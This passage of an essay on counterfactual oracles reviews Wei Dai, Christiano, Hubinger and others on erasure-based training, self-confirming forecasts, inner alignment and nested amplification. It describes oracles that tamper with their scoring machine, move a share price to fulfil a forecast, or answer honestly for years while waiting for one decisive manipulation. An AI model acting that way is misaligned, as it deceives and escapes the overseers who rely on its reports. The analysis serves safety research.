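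They also discussed a language-model version of the counterfactual oracle, in which a random number generator decides whether the erasure happens. This is better than asking about a world where people ignore a powerful AI for no reason, which would itself look suspicious. But the model may assign some probability to the draw being rigged. If a fair draw has a 1% chance of producing an erasure, and the model assigns a 0.1% chance to a hidden AI that would rig the draw to produce one, then after an erasure it should assign about a 9% chance to that AI being there. If erasures were rarer, this probability would be higher.

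Hubinger and colleagues were generally pessimistic about this approach and concluded that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AIs. Even if nobody reads one model's output, other AIs may be predicting what it would have been, and people may act on those predictions. Users could ask about a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, for instance, but the model may still treat it as plausible that a powerful AI already exists and is faking the evidence. Removing AI-written text from the training data has a similar weakness, because an AI could manipulate people into writing what it wants. The same objection applies to Wei Dai's private forum.

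The result was much the situation cousin_it had described. Predicting the future is fairly safe if unaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in it, and dangerous if they are likely to. Without some way around this, the method works only where things would have gone well anyway.

In 2019 the AI in Leong's question was hypothetical. Language models now help to write research, so an AI would probably write or co-write some of the best posts of a coming quarter even if nothing went wrong. Most of these posts would be harmless, but Wei Dai's assurance that the oracle only shows people what they would have written themselves would no longer hold. A private team could partly restore that assurance by promising to work without AI for the quarter after an erasure. The team would seldom have to keep that promise, but the oracle's posts would only be as good as what researchers write unaided, which may be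 well below what the same team now writes with AI.

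## Whether training would produce such an oracle

The case for the counterfactual oracle assumes an AI whose only goal is a low loss in its own episode. Programmers can't write that goal into a machine by hand, so they would have to train a system and hope it ended up with that goal. In *Contest*, Wei Dai said the proposals were starting to look like an attempt to build supervised learning on top of reinforcement learning, because supervised learning seemed less prone to manipulation. Wei Dai asked whether it would ever make sense to do this instead of using supervised learning directly.

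In supervised learning, a program compares the system's answer with a correct answer from elsewhere, called the label. Training then adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to bring its answers closer to the labels. Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of labels. The system tries different actions, and training makes the ones that raised the score more likely, even if they raised it by tampering with the scoring.

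An ordinary oracle, whose answer people read, has an expected loss of *v*(*a*) + (*a* − *m*(*a*))². Reinforcement learning follows the slope of this whole expression:

*v*′(*a*) + 2(*a* − *m*(*a*))(1 − *m*′(*a*)).

The terms *v*′(*a*) and *m*′(*a*) measure how the answer changes the outcome's variance and mean, and they reward the oracle for that influence. A supervised step treats the label as fixed, so its average gradient is 2(*a* − *m*(*a*)), which includes neither term and so doesn't reward influence.

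Supervised learning can still go wrong if the answers affect the labels. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy market, the company would make a profit of 6 without a forecast, but makes 4.2 + 0.6*a* when the public reads a forecast of *a*. If the programmers publish every forecast and use the resulting profit as the next label, a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, a forecast of 7.8 leads to 8.88, and the forecasts climb towards the self-confirming prediction of 10.5, even though the system has no incentive to produce it.

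### Erasure as a choice of training runs

On 10 September, ten days after the contest closed, Wei Dai (2019) answered this question in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post mainly for newcomers. It explains that an erasure means the programmers use that run for training, so the counterfactual oracle can be a supervised learning system from the start.

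The label has to come from a process that the oracle can't influence, so the oracle's answer stays locked away until a simple program measures its distance from the label. The people who produce the label may read the question. The learning is also "online", meaning that it never stops, so the oracle can adjust when the world changes. A random draw picks the training runs after the oracle has answered.

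Wei Dai credited this to Paul Christiano, who had called it "counterfactual oversight" in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Trained systems can fail because the world drifts away from their training data, or because the data contain a coincidental pattern that doesn't hold in use. Christiano's remedy for both is to keep labelling a random sample of the real cases. If the system can't predict which cases will be sampled, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the rest. In symbols, the draw *E* is independent of the question *x* and the answer *a*, so the pair (*x*, *a*) has the same distribution whether *E* is 1 or 0.

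Christiano's version is a form of human imitation. The system does what it predicts a person would have told it to do, and occasionally a random draw requires someone to ask that person. Wei Dai's committee entry works the same way.

The guarantee is statistical, however. With a 1% chance of erasure, a system that occasionally gives a dangerous answer will show people an average of 99 such answers before one occurs in a training run, no matter how rare they are. That many errors are acceptable in a spam filter but not in an oracle whose worst answer could lead to its release.

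Christiano considered the full scheme overkill in most cases and expected people to find less demanding substitutes. Wei Dai's forum-posts entry would get a new label only about once every 25 years, so the oracle would have to learn nearly everything from old posts beforehand. But training would then no longer resemble use, because an oracle can easily distinguish a past quarter from a future one. The draw would take decades to reveal whether the oracle behaves differently on new questions.

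### Four problems that Wei Dai left open

Wei Dai did not think any of this made the oracle safe, and called Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their two designs are "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading. One problem was that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly, possibly malignly, while still adjusting to a change in the world. Wei Dai listed four others.

The oracle might come to believe that it is probably in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation will change the label at a certain point. If it gives this a 90% chance and expects the new label to be a text that would help aliens take over the real Earth, it may write that text on the real Earth too, because it can't tell which Earth it is on.

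A hostile agent on the real Earth could also take control of the label or the reward. Armstrong's analysis of an AI that rewards the oracle covers one such case, but Wei Dai also had in mind an unfriendly government, which might already exist.

The third problem is that an oracle that can't predict people exactly has to simplify, and the result may be a human-like agent with values that no human has. For instance, it might reproduce a researcher's style and technical skill but not the scruples that kept certain ideas out of the researcher's posts. This difference would hardly affect a score based on similarity to published text.

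The last problem is inner alignment. Even with the right loss and honest labels, training may produce a model that pursues some other goal. Most of the discussion under the post was about this.

### Turner's objection

The post originally claimed that an oracle could not tamper with its score if its answer was locked away and the scoring program was simple enough. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought this was a large assumption, because a physical machine computes the score and the oracle's actions can affect that machine. He argued that making the machine hard to hack has the same weakness as putting an AI in a box, because "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

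Wei Dai asked whether the risk would at least be much smaller if people did not look at the answers before producing the labels. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard training method, would not optimise for tampering. Gradient descent changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current example. An oracle that hacked its way to a loss of zero would stop changing, but so would a model that interfered with its training in any other way. Christiano therefore thought this was an inner alignment problem.

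Wei Dai reasoned that training might produce a model whose goal is to give an answer close to the label, or one whose goal is to make the scoring machine report a small number. The two behave identically in every run without tampering, so researchers couldn't distinguish them by their scores and would have to find out how they work internally.

Wei Dai soon noticed that even a model whose goal was to give an answer close to the label could be dangerous, since it might change the label. If an oracle has forecast a share price of $1,200 and can escape its box, it can make the forecast exact by moving the price. Users need a model that tries to get close to the label but acts as if it had no influence over it. Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent", asked whether training could produce one, and added a note to the post about the change of mind.

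Supervised learning gives some reason for hope, since each training step also treats the label as fixed. But this only describes how training changes the parameters, so a model that learned to plan in order to predict well could still learn that it can alter labels.

### Goals that outlast the episode

The contest rules call for an oracle that optimizes only for a single episode, and the commenters on Wei Dai's post disagreed about whether training would produce one. A participant, Ofer, described a method that would not produce one. If the model achieves its goal in an episode, the method leaves it unchanged, and if the model fails, the method replaces all its parameters with random ones. A model that succeeds 90% of the time lasts ten episodes on average, and one that succeeds 99% of the time lasts a hundred. If a model can get from 90% to 99% by using each episode to make later ones easier,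 the method will tend to keep it.

Christiano replied that this method essentially ignores the boundaries between episodes, whereas most commonly used methods are known to optimise performance within each episode, at least roughly. Wei Dai made a similar point about gradient descent, which uses the loss in the current episode and so should push the model away from sacrificing accuracy now for an easier task later. Ofer came to agree about gradient descent, but thought the argument might still apply to methods modelled on evolution.

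Hubinger was more worried because, even if nothing in the training rewards long-term goals, a model that has them may be simpler, and so easier for training to find, than one whose concern ends at an artificial boundary. Wei Dai answered that some parameters probably control how far ahead a model looks, and that gradient descent would keep reducing them. Hubinger objected that in current reinforcement learning such a setting applies only between the steps of an episode. An agent that has learned to care about the next step might naturally go on caring after the episode ends.

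Wei Dai pointed out that a supervised oracle doesn't need to have any steps, but conceded that inner alignment could fail in many other ways. Solving inner alignment in general would probably be better than preventing these failures one at a time.

The random draw gives some support to Wei Dai's side. An oracle with long-term plans has to put any manipulative text into its answer before it knows whether people will read it. In one run out of a hundred, only the scoring program sees the text, the loss goes up, and training weakens whatever produced it. This works against an oracle that often tries small manipulations, but it does little against one that answers honestly for years while waiting for a question where a single manipulative answer would be enough. Until then, that oracle scores the same as one with no such plan.

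### Consulting the oracle to produce its own label

Hubinger's entry in *Contest* has the oracle help to write the answer that it must predict. The entry builds on iterated amplification, a plan in which a person answers hard questions by breaking them into easier ones for an AI, and the AI then learns to imitate the person with that help. If an erasure hides the oracle's answer to a question *Q*, a person answers *Q* and may ask the oracle *M* any other question along the way. Each of those questions has its own random draw. The loss is

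*L*<sub>M</sub> = *d*(*H*(*Q*|*M*), *M*(*Q*)),

where *H*(*Q*|*M*) is the person's answer, *M*(*Q*) is the hidden one and *d* measures the distance between them.

Suppose *Q* is whether a plan for a safe AI would work. The person asks the oracle about the weak points of each step, can usually read the replies, and writes a verdict. The oracle's replies have now influenced the label, which the supervised training design was supposed to prevent.

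Wei Dai worried that the oracle would answer the smaller questions in a way that made the main answer easier to predict. For example, if it reported that every step was sound, the person would nearly always approve the plan. Christiano replied that the oracle's score for each question depends on its answer to that question, so an oracle that optimizes only its current score gains nothing by making another question easier. An oracle that optimizes more than its current score is a problem anyway, because it could use its current answer to get an easier question later.

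Wei Dai thought nesting could still make things worse. Suppose the oracle cares about doing well on a fixed range of questions. If questions come one after another, manipulation can change which ones it gets, but not its score on any particular one. If they are nested, however, its answers to the smaller questions can raise its score on the main one. Another participant gave an extreme example, in which the oracle answers every question with a convincing argument for repeating that same argument. The person then repeats it, which makes the oracle's prediction perfect.

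Hubinger considered scoring the oracle only when erasures also hid its answers to all the smaller questions. With a 1% chance of erasure and just three smaller questions, this would happen in one run out of 100 million. Wei Dai added that people would then have to answer everything themselves. If each question led to three more for five levels, they would have 364 questions to answer. Wei Dai did not see what advantage the scheme had over letting people think for a while and write down their thoughts, as in the forum-posts entry.

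Hubinger also proposed subtracting the average loss on the other questions from each question's loss, so that copies of the oracle could not all gain by cooperating. But the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the answer to the current question, so gradient descent makes the same changes to the model with or without it. As Hubinger acknowledged, the fix works only if programmers can already produce a model whose goal is to minimize exactly the loss they specify.

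Christiano thought that arguing about what an oracle stands to gain was a "doomed game". A trained model might manipulate even if it gains nothing by doing so, since training may not produce a model that reasons about what it gains. Christiano wanted arguments that a model with the right property exists and that training will find it. Wei Dai pointed out that this seemed to be an objection to the contest itself, which asked entrants to reason from incentives. Armstrong wrote in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* that Christiano's critique had helped him better understand both their approaches.

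### Predicting researchers and doing research

Developers of large language models took the direct route that Wei Dai had asked about. They first train a model to predict text that people have already written, so a new model cannot have influenced its own labels. The forum's July 2020 discussion of asking a future "GPT-N" for an Alignment Forum post grew out of Wei Dai's entry. The suggested prompt was the opening of a series about how to audit the thinking of complex machine learning models. One participant posted a continuation that a language model had written. It began by introducing a comparison of the different approaches, but then digressed into definitions of artificial intelligence.

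Ofer imagined a more capable model that had learned to predict human writing perfectly, except that some of its answers were manipulative when a prompt looked like an attempt to automate AI safety research. Tests on ordinary text would not reveal this. Random erasures eventually would, but training only on old text doesn't include them.

*Virtual comments*, a 2024 proposal on the writer Gwern's website, applies the idea on a smaller scale. It suggests training a model on LessWrong's posts, comments and karma to predict how particular members would respond to a draft, so that the author can address obvious criticisms before publishing. If the forum's later discussions became training data, however, the labels would no longer be independent of the model's predictions, because authors would have read the predictions and changed their posts. Keeping the labels independent would require authors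 to publish some randomly chosen drafts without seeing the predicted comments.

Training a model to imitate people also doesn't limit its abilities to theirs. An author may spend a week on a post and still make a mistake. To predict the post, the model has to anticipate what the author will work out in that week and which mistake will remain. A model that can do this reliably must in some respects be more capable than the author, so the human quality of its output is weak evidence of how safe it would be if it had goals of its own.

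Developers now train models as predictors first and then add reinforcement learning, the reverse of the order that puzzled Wei Dai in 2019. Wei Dai later wondered whether this was because language models still reasoned too poorly for iterated amplification to raise their abilities without limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model more capable than the people it learned from, but it also brings back the incentive to tamper with the score.

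Wei Dai's oracle for predicting forum posts could be trained without reinforcement learning, but it would still have to be good at research. To predict a post announcing a new training method, it would have to work out the method before the researchers did and without their experiments.
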